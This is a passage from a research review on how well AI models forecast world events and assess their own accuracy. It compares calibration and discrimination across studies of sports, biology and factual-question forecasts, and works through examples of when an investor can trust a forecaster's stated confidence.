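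Even a single finished forecast showed what a model's forecasts depend on better than the model's advance prediction did. Cruxes that the researchers extracted from one basketball forecast fell only 6.4 points below the shuffled overlap, while the predicted cruxes fell 26.8 points below it in the same comparison. Having a model make several forecasts and comparing them is therefore a better way to learn what its forecast depends on than asking it in advance. But the study doesn't show that the forecasts were badly calibrated, since a model can give good probabilities without being able to say in advance what might change them. The study also counted every crux equally, so the questions the models missed may mostly be ones that would hardly have changed the forecast.

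### The same kind of evidence

The fourth test of whether forecasting and self-assessment are the same skill is whether they use the same information or mechanism. When models predict their own success, most of the useful information seems to be available to outsiders too. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model on the right and wrong answers of eight models. For each of the eight, it predicted success better than a predictor trained only on that model's answers, with an AUROC 0.041 higher on average. Records of other models' mistakes therefore help to predict a model's own, just as the outcomes of past elections help to predict the next one.

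This fits the view that self-assessment is ordinary forecasting about oneself. The main exception is remembering facts, where Ashuach and colleagues found a small signal specific to each model. But self-assessment and forecasting could use the same kind of evidence through different mechanisms, and none of these studies disabled parts of a network to see whether the two fail together.

Forecasting events and judging one's own limits also require different information. A model can learn from its training text how often governments fall or companies go bankrupt, but that text may contain little about the model's own mistakes, especially if the model is new. The model could therefore forecast events well and still misjudge its own limits, even if it used the same method for both.

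## Models tested on both the world and themselves

When separate studies measure forecasting and self-assessment, differences in skill are hard to tell apart from differences in models, questions and scoring. A few studies avoid part of this problem by giving people and models both kinds of question, or by training a model on one kind and testing it on another.

### From football to drawings

The football experiment by Cash and colleagues was the first of five. In the second, 106 people and two chatbots predicted the winners of nine Oscar categories the day before the March 2024 ceremony. The other three tasks had answers that were already settled. Participants guessed what 20 quick sketches showed, answered 22 trivia questions about popular culture, or answered 30 questions about an unnamed American university, such as whether the women's basketball team had better grades than the men's.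 They rated their confidence in every answer and estimated how many they had got right, either at the end or, for the campus questions, after each round of ten. In the last three tasks, they also predicted their score beforehand, after a short practice round that showed them the correct answers.

The table gives each group's average score and estimates as percentages, and its AUROC over all its answers together.

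| Task | Who | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 61% | | 59% | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT | 66% | | 67% | 0.55 |
| | Bard | 57% | | 66% | 0.60 |
| Oscars | People | 41% | | 48% | 0.58 |
| | ChatGPT | 58% | | 65% | 0.75 |
| | Gemini | 68% | | 68% | 0.58 |
| Drawings | People | 62% | 66% | 64% | 0.79 |
| | ChatGPT | 63% | 66% | 80% | 0.76 |
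| | Gemini | 5% | 50% | 72% | 0.74 |
| Trivia | People | 52% | 51% | 44% | 0.50 |
| | ChatGPT | 63% | 78% | 78% | 0.57 |
| | Gemini | 45% | 67% | 75% | 0.62 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 73% | 64% | 68% | 0.65 |
| | Claude Haiku | 60% | 67% | 62% | 0.48 |
| Campus facts | People | 52% | 60% | 56% | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT | 54% | 76% | 76% | 0.54 |
| | Gemini | 56% | 59% | 67% | 0.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 64% | 63% | 68% | 0.52 |
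| | Claude Haiku | 47% | 60% | 58% | 0.54 |

ChatGPT estimated its average success rate on football picks well but showed almost no ability to tell which picks would fail. It predicted that 67.1% of its picks would be right, and 66.4% were. However, nine weeks of games are too few to pin down its real success rate, which could plausibly have been anywhere from 57% to 76%. Its estimate also hardly changed from week to week (a standard deviation of 2.2 points), while its success rate varied much more (12.5 points). Its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separated right picks from wrong ones, was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

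Luck limits how accurately anyone can predict their own success rate. A forecaster who picks 15 games a week, and knows that each pick has a 66% chance of being right, will still misjudge her weekly success rate by about 10 points on average. ChatGPT misjudged its own by 9.4 points, so better self-knowledge could hardly have reduced its error. People misjudged theirs by 15.7 points, and would have been off by about 10 even if they had all known their true chances of being right.

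Gemini's results on the drawings were the reverse. It predicted that it would identify an average of 10.03 of the 20 drawings, identified 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40. Yet its AUROC was 0.74, because it tended to give its few correct guesses more confidence than its wrong ones. That figure is uncertain because only about 28 of the 600 guesses were correct. Still, a model can badly misjudge its overall score while its confidence partly separates right answers from wrong ones.

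The experiments can't establish that chatbots judge the world better than they judge themselves, because different models did the tasks at different times. The football and Oscar forecasts came from ChatGPT-3.5 and early versions of Google's model between November 2023 and March 2024. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did the drawing task a few months later. In early 2025, ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude models answered the trivia and campus questions, while Gemini 1.5 Flash answered the trivia questions and the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the campus ones. Cash and colleagues noticed that the chatbots discriminated at least as well as people on both sets of future events and had more mixed results on the other tasks, but they call this pattern "highly confounded by time". Repeating a task doesn't help much either, because the questions stay the same. ChatGPT's AUROC of 0.75 on the Oscars,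 for example, comes from 15 attempts at the same nine categories.

The three tasks about settled facts also differed more from one another than from the forecasts. People's AUROC was 0.79 for drawings but 0.50 for trivia. Skill probably explains much of this gap, since people got only 52% of the two-choice trivia questions right.

For both people and machines, the type of task seems to matter more than whether the question is about the future. The studies can't show whether the same people are good at both knowing their own limits and forecasting, because each study recruited different participants.

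### Who learns from the attempt?

People should learn something about how well they can do a task by trying it. Cash and colleagues measured this by comparing the average error in participants' predictions with the average error in their later estimates. On the drawings, the error fell from 2.95 drawings to 2.36. On the campus questions, it fell from 4.84 to 4.28, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and on trivia it didn't change significantly.

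ChatGPT's error on the drawings rose from 1.47 to 3.67, and Gemini's from 9.10 to 13.47. Gemini also got worse on the other two tasks, trivia and campus facts. Claude Haiku improved on both, while Claude Sonnet improved on trivia but got worse on campus facts. The researchers suggest that people can use the experience of answering, such as struggling to remember something, to judge how well they did, and that chatbots mostly lack such cues.

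The averages in the table suggest a simpler explanation for part of this. People's estimates fell after every task, whether or not they had been too high. This helped on the drawings and campus questions, where people had started out overconfident. On trivia, it left them expecting to score below the 50% they could have got by guessing. Claude Haiku started out overconfident both times, and its estimates also fell both times. The estimates of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet always rose, which improved Sonnet's estimate on trivia, where its prediction had been too low.

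A steady rise or fall in confidence can therefore look like learning. The intelligence analysts' lower confidence after their course similarly helped on one test and hurt on the other. The drawings are the best evidence that people did learn something. People's average estimate fell by only 0.23 drawings, but their average error fell by 0.59, so many of their estimates must have moved closer to their own scores.

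### Newer models before and after answering

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimate their chance of answering a question correctly, answer it, and then estimate the chance that their answer was right. The questions covered factual recall, logic and mathematics.

| Model | Subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
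|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Calibration and discrimination each improved in five of the six rows after the models answered the questions, though many of the changes are small compared with their margins of error. The clearest gain was Claude's on mathematics. Its confidence before solving the problems didn't separate the ones it would get right from the ones it would get wrong, but its confidence afterwards did so fairly well.

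The older chatbots became worse calibrated after a task, but newer models don't seem to when they judge one answer at a time. Judging one answer is easier than estimating a total after ten or more, or judging progress on a long programming task, where Barkan and colleagues found that most models' estimates didn't improve as they worked.

The calibration errors are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. If a model usually gets 90% right, this removes many of its correct answers, so the same confidence exceeds its accuracy by more.

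### Two kinds of confidence at the World Cup

In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup before they were played. For every match, each model gave the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win after 90 minutes, and rated its confidence in the forecast from 0 to 1. The study varied when the forecasts were made, how the instructions were worded and whether the models could search the web, for a total of 8,736 forecasts.

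The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546. Each score adds up the squared errors on all three outcomes, so a forecaster who always gives each outcome a one-in-three chance would score 0.667. Gemini scored 0.497 with web search two hours before kick-off, and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498.

To check calibration, the researchers averaged the seven models' probabilities for each match. These averages were fairly close to how often the outcomes happened and showed no consistent bias. Draws were forecast at 24.7% on average and happened 27.9% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance with so few matches. Averaging can hide individual models' errors, but it hid little here because the models' forecasts were so alike, with an average correlation of 0.943 between pairs of models.

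The similarity also means that seven models provide little more evidence than one. Averaging their forecasts improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. Before the tournament, each model predicted the winner of every group four times, under different conditions. For one group, all 28 predictions named Portugal, but Colombia won.

Forecasts with higher confidence ratings were more accurate on average. Schröder and colleagues ranked the ratings separately for each model and set of conditions, since one model's 0.7 may mean something different from another's, and then grouped the forecasts by rank. From the lowest-confidence group to the highest, the average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.620 to 0.423. The share of matches in which the outcome rated most likely happened rose from 49.8% to 73.1%.

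### Does the rating add anything to the forecast?

The models could have produced this pattern without any separate knowledge of themselves. A forecaster should expect a better score on matches with a strong favourite. If a model reports high confidence whenever there is one, its rating will predict its score, but users could already get the same information from the probabilities.

The earlier formula for a forecaster's expected score, 1 − S, where S is the sum of the squared probabilities, shows how much this explanation could account for. One of the two invented forecasts below gives the most likely outcome about the same chance as it had in the lowest confidence group, and the other gives it about the same chance as in the highest.

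| Forecast for the three outcomes | S | Expected score | Actual score of the matching group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 26%, 24% | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.620 |
| 73%, 17%, 10% | 0.572 | 0.428 | 0.423 |

The expected scores almost match the real ones, so calibrated forecasts without confidence ratings could show the same improvement from evenly matched games to lopsided ones. The fall from 0.620 to 0.423 is therefore not evidence of extra self-knowledge. The ratings weren't necessarily redundant, though, because the real forecasts within each group varied.

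A fairer test would compare each forecast's score with the score its own probabilities imply. If q is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that happened, its actual score is 1 − 2q + S, so

actual score − expected score = 2(S − q)

For example, suppose a model gives the three outcomes of a match probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, so that S is 0.445. If the favourite wins, the difference is 2 × (0.445 − 0.60) = −0.31, which is better than expected. If the 25% outcome happens, it is 2 × (0.445 − 0.25) = 0.39, which is worse. Over many calibrated forecasts, these differences average to zero.

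An analyst could calculate the average difference for each confidence group. If it is close to zero in every group, the ratings add no information about the scores beyond what the probabilities already provide. If the scores are better than expected in the high-confidence group and worse than expected in the low-confidence one, the ratings contain extra information that the model should have used in its forecasts, for instance by giving 70% instead of 60% to the favourites in its high-confidence group. The researchers have published all the forecasts, so anyone can run this test, though 104 matches may be too few to reveal a small effect.

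The rating could also express how firm the evidence behind a forecast is, which doesn't affect the score. A model might give a 50% chance to a team it knows well and to one it knows almost nothing about, just as a forecaster gives 50% both to a fair coin and to a coin with an unknown bias. If the rating reflects this difference, low-rated forecasts should change more when news arrives. The researchers collected forecasts when each stage of the tournament opened, and again 24 hours and two hours before kick-off, so the same data could test this too. The instructions described the rating only as "the model's confidence in the overall forecast", which fits either meaning.

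### Which predictions is a model good at?

Before using a model for a new kind of prediction, people may want to know whether it will do well. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets. In one task, a model used a diabetic patient's details to estimate the chance that the patient would be back in hospital within 30 days. Another task concerned flight delays.

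For each of the 31 main tasks, the model received only a description of the task before predicting its own AUROC or rating its likely skill. The three smaller models' self-ratings were essentially unrelated to their performance. GPT-4o, the most capable of the four, could predict to some extent which tasks it would do well on.

The spread of a model's probabilities across the cases in a task was a better guide to its performance than its self-assessment. The researchers measured this spread without using any outcomes. It accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUROC between tasks for GPT-4o, and 27% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A model that gives almost every patient the same probability can't be separating those who will return to hospital from those who won't. However, a wide spread doesn't guarantee good performance, since extreme probabilities can also be wrong.

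Doing well on one task was also a poor predictor of doing well on a related one. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in AUROC was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks that used the same dataset. A model that can predict people's incomes from a survey may fail to predict their journey times from the same survey.

The models' probabilities were more useful on single cases. They were poorly calibrated, often too high or too low for nearly everyone. But predictions closer to 0% or 100% were more often right, so a user could accept those and have a person check the rest. The AUROC for separating a model's right predictions from its wrong ones varied widely, from about 0.4, which is worse than guessing, to nearly 0.9.

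This method worked best on the tasks the models were good at, partly because AUROC for self-assessment rises with skill even when insight stays the same. The pattern still matters to users, because a model's confidence is least helpful on the tasks where it makes the most mistakes, and the models could not reliably identify those tasks when asked. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o's better results suggest that newer models may do better.

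### Does training carry over?

Another way to test whether the two skills are the same is to train a model on one and measure the other. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained versions of the open model Qwen3 on forecasting questions generated from news stories. The models gave a short answer and the probability that it was right. Their calibration improved both on the forecasts and on general benchmarks that did not involve forecasting.

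This is encouraging, but the training was already a form of self-assessment, because the models practised judging whether their own answers about future events were right. The result doesn't show that forecasting practice helps a model predict whether it will succeed at a task it hasn't tried.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) tested how far self-assessment training carries over from one subject to others. The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 30,000 mathematics problems. Each model stated its confidence before it began to reason and again after it answered. The researchers scored the first estimate against the share of the model's repeated attempts that succeeded, and the second against whether that answer was right. They also rewarded correct answers, so that a model couldn't do well by giving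 wrong answers with low confidence.

They then tested the second estimate on new mathematics problems and on questions about graduate-level science (GPQA), general trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA).

| Model | Test | ECE untrained | ECE trained | AUROC untrained | AUROC trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| | GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
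| | TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| | SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| 30 billion | Mathematics | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 |
| | GPQA | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| | SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

Calibration improved everywhere, but discrimination improved less evenly. On GPQA, the smaller model became far better calibrated but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so it had mostly learned to lower its confidence. The larger model improved at both. Ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers made calibration worse, raising the larger model's calibration error on GPQA from 0.248 to 0.400.

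Even after training, the larger model's calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.399. Nearly all of that error must have been overconfidence, because the models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. A user who relied on the model's improved record in mathematics would have been badly misled about obscure facts.

### A scale that fits only one kind of test

A model can appear to have learned calibration when it has learned only its average accuracy. Finlay and colleagues also trained the larger model with a simplified version of an earlier method, in which it stated its confidence only before reasoning. In mathematics, its calibration error was 0.023, almost as low as with their own method, but its AUROC was 0.508, which means its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Its calibration was much worse outside mathematics.

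| Test | Share right | ECE | Error from always saying 80.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.191 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.756 |

The last column shows that a model could get nearly the same errors by giving 80.5% confidence every time. By contrast, the model trained with CALIBER lowered its confidence on the harder science questions. It got 82% of the mathematics problems right and 58% of the GPQA questions, and its errors on both were so low that its average confidence must have dropped by at least 19 points.

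The clearest evidence that calibration and discrimination carry over differently comes from *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026). The paper builds a test from 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The model reads the results of up to 16 related experiments and gives the probability that another experiment, whose result it can't see, supports the hypothesis. These are world questions because the result doesn't depend on who predicts it.

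GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, both 2026 models, could tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. But they generally assigned the hypotheses probabilities that were too low. As a result, their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Telling models that half the hypotheses were true made them somewhat better calibrated but worse at telling the hypotheses apart.

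The researchers then trained a version of Qwen3 to output a probability directly. It reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. To see whether the model had learned something general, they trained it on two of the test's three fields (drug effects, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and traits) and tested it on the third. Depending on the field, it kept 26% to 70% of the performance, measured by Brier score, that it had when trained on all three. They split the score into its parts and found that calibration, but not discrimination, had carried over. The model's probabilities were still on a sensible scale in the new field, but it lacked the knowledge to rank the hypotheses.

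We would expect this result if calibration were a general skill and discrimination depended on knowing the subject. But Igoe and colleagues had chosen the hypotheses so that exactly half were true in every field. They point out a simpler explanation, that a model with no information about the third field could stay calibrated by keeping its probabilities near 50%, as Ada does. If only 5% of the hypotheses in the new field had been true, this strategy would have failed as badly as assigning 80.5% did on SimpleQA. A better test would change the share of true hypotheses between training and testing, and check whether the model's probabilities change to match.

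Kale found less carry-over between very different subjects. For each of five open models, one simple program read the model's internal activity after it had answered a question and estimated confidence in the answer. Kale trained another program to predict that estimate from the model's activity before it answered. On factual questions, this training reduced the calibration error of the early prediction from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 for the program that read the activity after the answer. The method still helped on a new set of questions from the same subject, at least with a few hundred training examples. It gave no consistent benefit when Kale trained it on one subject, such as factual recall, and tested it on another, such as mathematics.

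That result is compatible with the gains that Finlay and colleagues found, because they changed the model, while Kale trained a separate program to interpret an unchanged model. The signs that a model is about to fail may differ between recalling a fact and solving a problem, so a program that has learned one set can miss the other.

Another test in the biology experiments required a model to anticipate something about its own judgment. The model received a hypothesis and 16 experiments with hidden results, and had to choose which result to see first. The best choice is the result most likely to make the forecaster more certain. Igoe and colleagues measured how many bits of uncertainty each choice removed from their trained forecaster's prediction.

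When the researchers asked models directly which experiment to choose, no model's choices gained more than 0.062 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for random choices. A version of Qwen3 they had trained to state calibrated probabilities did no better than the others. They then imagined possible results for each experiment, used a trained model to calculate how each result would change the forecast, and picked the experiment with the largest expected gain. This method gained up to 0.155 bits. The trained models' probabilities contained the information needed for a good choice, but learning to forecast well had not taught a model to make that choice when asked.

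## When to trust an AI forecaster that misjudges itself

A system can forecast events well but misjudge its own accuracy, and for many purposes this may not matter. Suppose a system has made 5,000 forecasts about whether companies would go bankrupt, and 70% of the companies it gave a 70% chance of bankruptcy went bankrupt. A bank can take the system's next 70% forecast at face value, whether the system calls it solid or a wild guess. If only 60% of those companies had gone bankrupt, the bank could treat a 70% forecast as a 60% chance. People similarly trust a thermometer, which cannot assess its own accuracy, because they have compared it with others.

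This argument applies when the next question resembles those in the record, the same system answers it, and people need only the average result at each stated probability. It is weaker when people have to choose which forecasts to act on, or decide whether to search further or ask an expert. It is weaker still when a question is unlike any in the record, or when the outcome depends on what the system itself can do.

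### What it is worth to tell forecasts apart

An investor receives 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts and can act on any of them. Acting on a right one gains 1, and acting on a wrong one costs 4. If a forecast has probability p of being right, acting on it gains on average

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

which is positive only if p is above 80%. Of the forecasts, 600 concern familiar subjects and are right 90% of the time. The other 400 concern unfamiliar subjects and are right 60% of the time. Acting on a familiar forecast therefore gains 0.5 on average, and acting on an unfamiliar one loses 1.

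The investor doesn't know which are which, and acts whenever the system states a confidence above 80%.

| Confidence the system states | Forecasts acted on | Right | Wrong | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% for familiar, 60% for unfamiliar | 600 | 540 | 60 | 300 |
| 95% for familiar, 85% for unfamiliar | 1,000 | 780 | 220 | −100 |
| 95% and 85%, corrected from the record | 600 | 540 | 60 | 300 |

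The system that always gives 78% is perfectly calibrated, since 780 of its 1,000 forecasts are right, but it is useless to this investor. A longer record wouldn't help, because the system gives every forecast the same probability. The system that gives 95% and 85% does more harm at first. But after learning the outcomes of 50 forecasts made at 85%, the investor would have seen about 30 right forecasts instead of the expected 42 or 43, and could stop acting on the 85% forecasts. Outsiders can therefore correct poor calibration more easily than poor discrimination.

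Separating the groups is valuable here only because the 80% threshold falls between them. If a wrong forecast cost 1 instead of 4, acting would be profitable at any probability above 50%. Even the 60% forecasts would be above that threshold, so an investor using any system in the table would act on every forecast and gain 560.

Being able to partly tell familiar forecasts from unfamiliar ones is also worth something. If the investor acts on a share g of the familiar forecasts and a share b of the unfamiliar ones, the total gain is 300g − 400b. With a rough check that lets through 80% of the familiar forecasts and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, the investor would earn 240 − 120 = 120.

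### The price of using only the safest answers

Someone who wants very few errors must discard many good answers too, unless the system discriminates extremely well. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of factual questions wrong. To cut its errors to 5% of the answers it gives, it has to withhold many correct answers:

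| AUROC of the model's confidence | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Under 5% |

In the studies reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Even forecasters who know themselves well may be unable to do much better, because chance decides some events. For example, nobody can tell in advance which of their guesses about a fair coin toss will be wrong.

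*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* measured an AUROC of 0.76 for the stated confidence of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. The model's stated percentages were too high. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. A user who acted on every answer given with more than 80% confidence could lose heavily at the investor's stakes.

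Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge doubtful answers appropriately instead of withholding them. This preserves useful information, and a probability forecast already hedges in this way. But the investor must still decide whether to act, so a hedge helps only if it separates the good forecasts from the bad ones. Yona and colleagues also want the hedge to match the model's internal uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would pass that test by stating it without a hedge, and they acknowledge that only more knowledge can fix such errors.

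### When to search further or ask a person

Suppose the investor can pay 0.7 to consult an expert who is always right. Consulting the expert before acting gains 0.3 per forecast, compared with 0.5 for acting directly on a familiar forecast and nothing for ignoring an unfamiliar one. With a system that separates the two groups, the investor acts directly on the familiar forecasts, earning 300, and consults the expert about the 400 unfamiliar ones, earning another 120, for a total of 420. With the system that always outputs 78%, the best plan is to consult the expert about all 1,000 forecasts, which earns 300.

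Yona and colleagues argue that a model with search tools still needs self-knowledge, because it must decide when to search and how far to trust the results. They cite several studies in which search agents searched more than necessary.

The right search can make a forecaster much more accurate. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. But extra information can also mislead. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news improved models' forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or recent events, or strayed from the question's exact definitions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* inserted one fabricated article into the prompts for 489 questions, and the model adopted the false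 evidence and openly cited it in 81% of cases.

In the same study, the researchers tested a way to decide which questions need more work that takes little computation. They had a larger model from the same family answer without reasoning first, and measured how it divided its probability among the possible answers. Letting the model skip reasoning on suitable questions cut the text it generated by 30% to 47% with no loss of accuracy.

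That is a good way to save effort but less useful for catching mistakes. When the immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually missing from the candidates. Reasoning corrected only 4% of these errors, and in 72% of cases the model settled on the same wrong answer. A model that is confident because it has never encountered the right answer will not flag the question for further search.

### Questions unlike those in the record

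In November 2026 Alexander asked how much AI systems' success would decline as forecasting questions became less ordinary. Conditional questions are an obvious example, since someone choosing a policy wants to know what will happen if they adopt it. Companies already sell conditional forecasts. The experts Alexander consulted expected AI systems to improve gradually at conditional forecasting, but thought the systems were still worse at it than the best superforecasters. They wouldn't guess whether the systems beat an ordinary intelligent person. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a test and may have an answer within months.

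A track record on conditional questions is also harder to build. If a system forecasts unemployment under each of two possible election winners, only one of the forecasts can be scored. Markets have the same problem, because they must refund bets when the condition isn't met, so few conditional questions have a market price that a system could copy. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that several systems copy market prices on ordinary questions.

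Even a perfect conditional forecast may not be enough for people to decide what to do. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being weak before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 40% if it is strong. Whoever wins, the chance of a recession the following year is 70% if the economy was weak and 20% if it was strong.

| Condition | Chance the economy was already weak | Chance of recession |
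|---|---|---|
| The opposition wins | 67% | 53% |
| The opposition loses | 25% | 33% |

A voter who saw only the last column might conclude that the opposition causes recessions, although the winner makes no difference in this example. To avoid this mistake, the forecast would need to hold the earlier state of the economy fixed. Alexander reports that forecasters could do this by adding the relevant background facts as conditions. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

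The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with a real election. This would give causal forecasts their own track record, but that record may not carry over to politics because the game has fixed, published rules.

### Questions about what the system can do

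A company might ask an AI system to write a plan and then estimate the chance that it will work. The system's record of forecasting elections is of little help here, because the plan's success depends partly on the system's own skill. The system also has the same blind spots in both tasks, so if it overlooked a legal obstacle while writing the plan, it will probably overlook it again while judging the plan. In the contractor experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models chose which programming jobs to accept, and even those that learned to turn work down kept overestimating their success.

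A better guide is how often the same system's plans for similar jobs have succeeded, or an estimate from someone who didn't write the plan. A new version of the system needs a new record, because its abilities have changed. Acting on the forecast can also distort the record. If a company gives extra help to every plan the system rates below 50%, more of those plans will succeed, and the system will look too pessimistic.

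The speed of AI progress is a less direct case, since it depends partly on how much AI systems can contribute to research. A good record on other subjects has been a poor guide to accuracy on this one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the rate reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematics problem on the scale of a Millennium Problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

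Records don't seem to carry over in the other direction either. Cleo Nardo observes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that some people earned a strong reputation by predicting AI's technical progress. In the best-known example, the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, most of the technical forecasts held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more from now on, so forecasters with an excellent record on AI may do worse.

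These misses don't prove that misjudging themselves makes AI forecasters wrong about AI. People made the same mistakes, and Todd blames his own partly on doubting that a recent acceleration would last. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem. Forecasts about AI progress also tend to fail together, because one unexpected acceleration can make dozens of them wrong. A long list of misses may therefore reflect only a few independent errors.

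Simple corrections are risky because the errors go in opposite directions. Language models usually overestimate their chances of succeeding at a particular task, while AI forecasters have underestimated the progress of AI as a whole. Lowering every optimistic forecast about AI would improve the first kind of forecast and make the second worse.

### Past scores by question type

The simplest substitute for self-knowledge is to sort past forecasts by subject and look up how often each group was right. This would solve the investor's problem in the example if the forecasts were sorted into familiar and unfamiliar subjects. In practice, the groups quickly become too small. If 1,000 past forecasts cover 20 subjects equally, each subject has 50. If 40 of those 50 were right, the true success rate could be from about 69% to 91%, so the investor couldn't tell whether acting on the forecasts would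 be profitable.

Subject may also be the wrong way to sort questions. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined exam questions assigned to computer security. They used a program that estimated the chance that each of a model's answers was right, and had already corrected its estimates by subject. Estimates between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, since they averaged 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right. But only 50.0% of the answers were right when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

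These groups are small (the percentages imply 34 and 53 answers), but they closely resemble the investor's. At the same stakes, someone relying only on the program's estimates would have ignored all 87 answers, while someone who also looked at the reasoning could have acted on the 53 better ones. Of those, 48 were right and 5 were wrong, for a gain of 28.

Corrections based on past scores can also fail when the questions change. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, 2026) fitted several such corrections to forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, then tested them on Kalshi questions. The table shows expected calibration error for forecasts by the model Qwen3-32B. Isotonic regression replaces each stated probability with the success rate of similar past forecasts, much as the investor did.

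| Method | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts as stated | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| A separately trained model | 0.046 | 0.059 |

Both simple corrections helped on the original sites but made things worse on the new one. So poor calibration is easy to fix only when new questions resemble the old ones.

### Spread among repeated forecasts

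Another substitute is to ask for the same forecast several times and distrust it when the answers vary. Dai and colleagues found that this spread predicted a forecast's Brier score better than the model's stated confidence, which was barely related to the score. But the spread was less informative among the most uncertain forecasts.

The amount of spread also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In tests of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, raising the temperature cut the share of answers that agreed with the most common one from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed at about 37% over almost the whole range. Spreads are therefore comparable only when measured at the same setting. Low spread doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

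Asking different models seems safer, but they often make the same errors. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With r = 0.5, seven models are worth 1.75 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two. In LLM-SoccerArena the seven models' forecasts were almost interchangeable, so their agreement was weak evidence that any of them was right.

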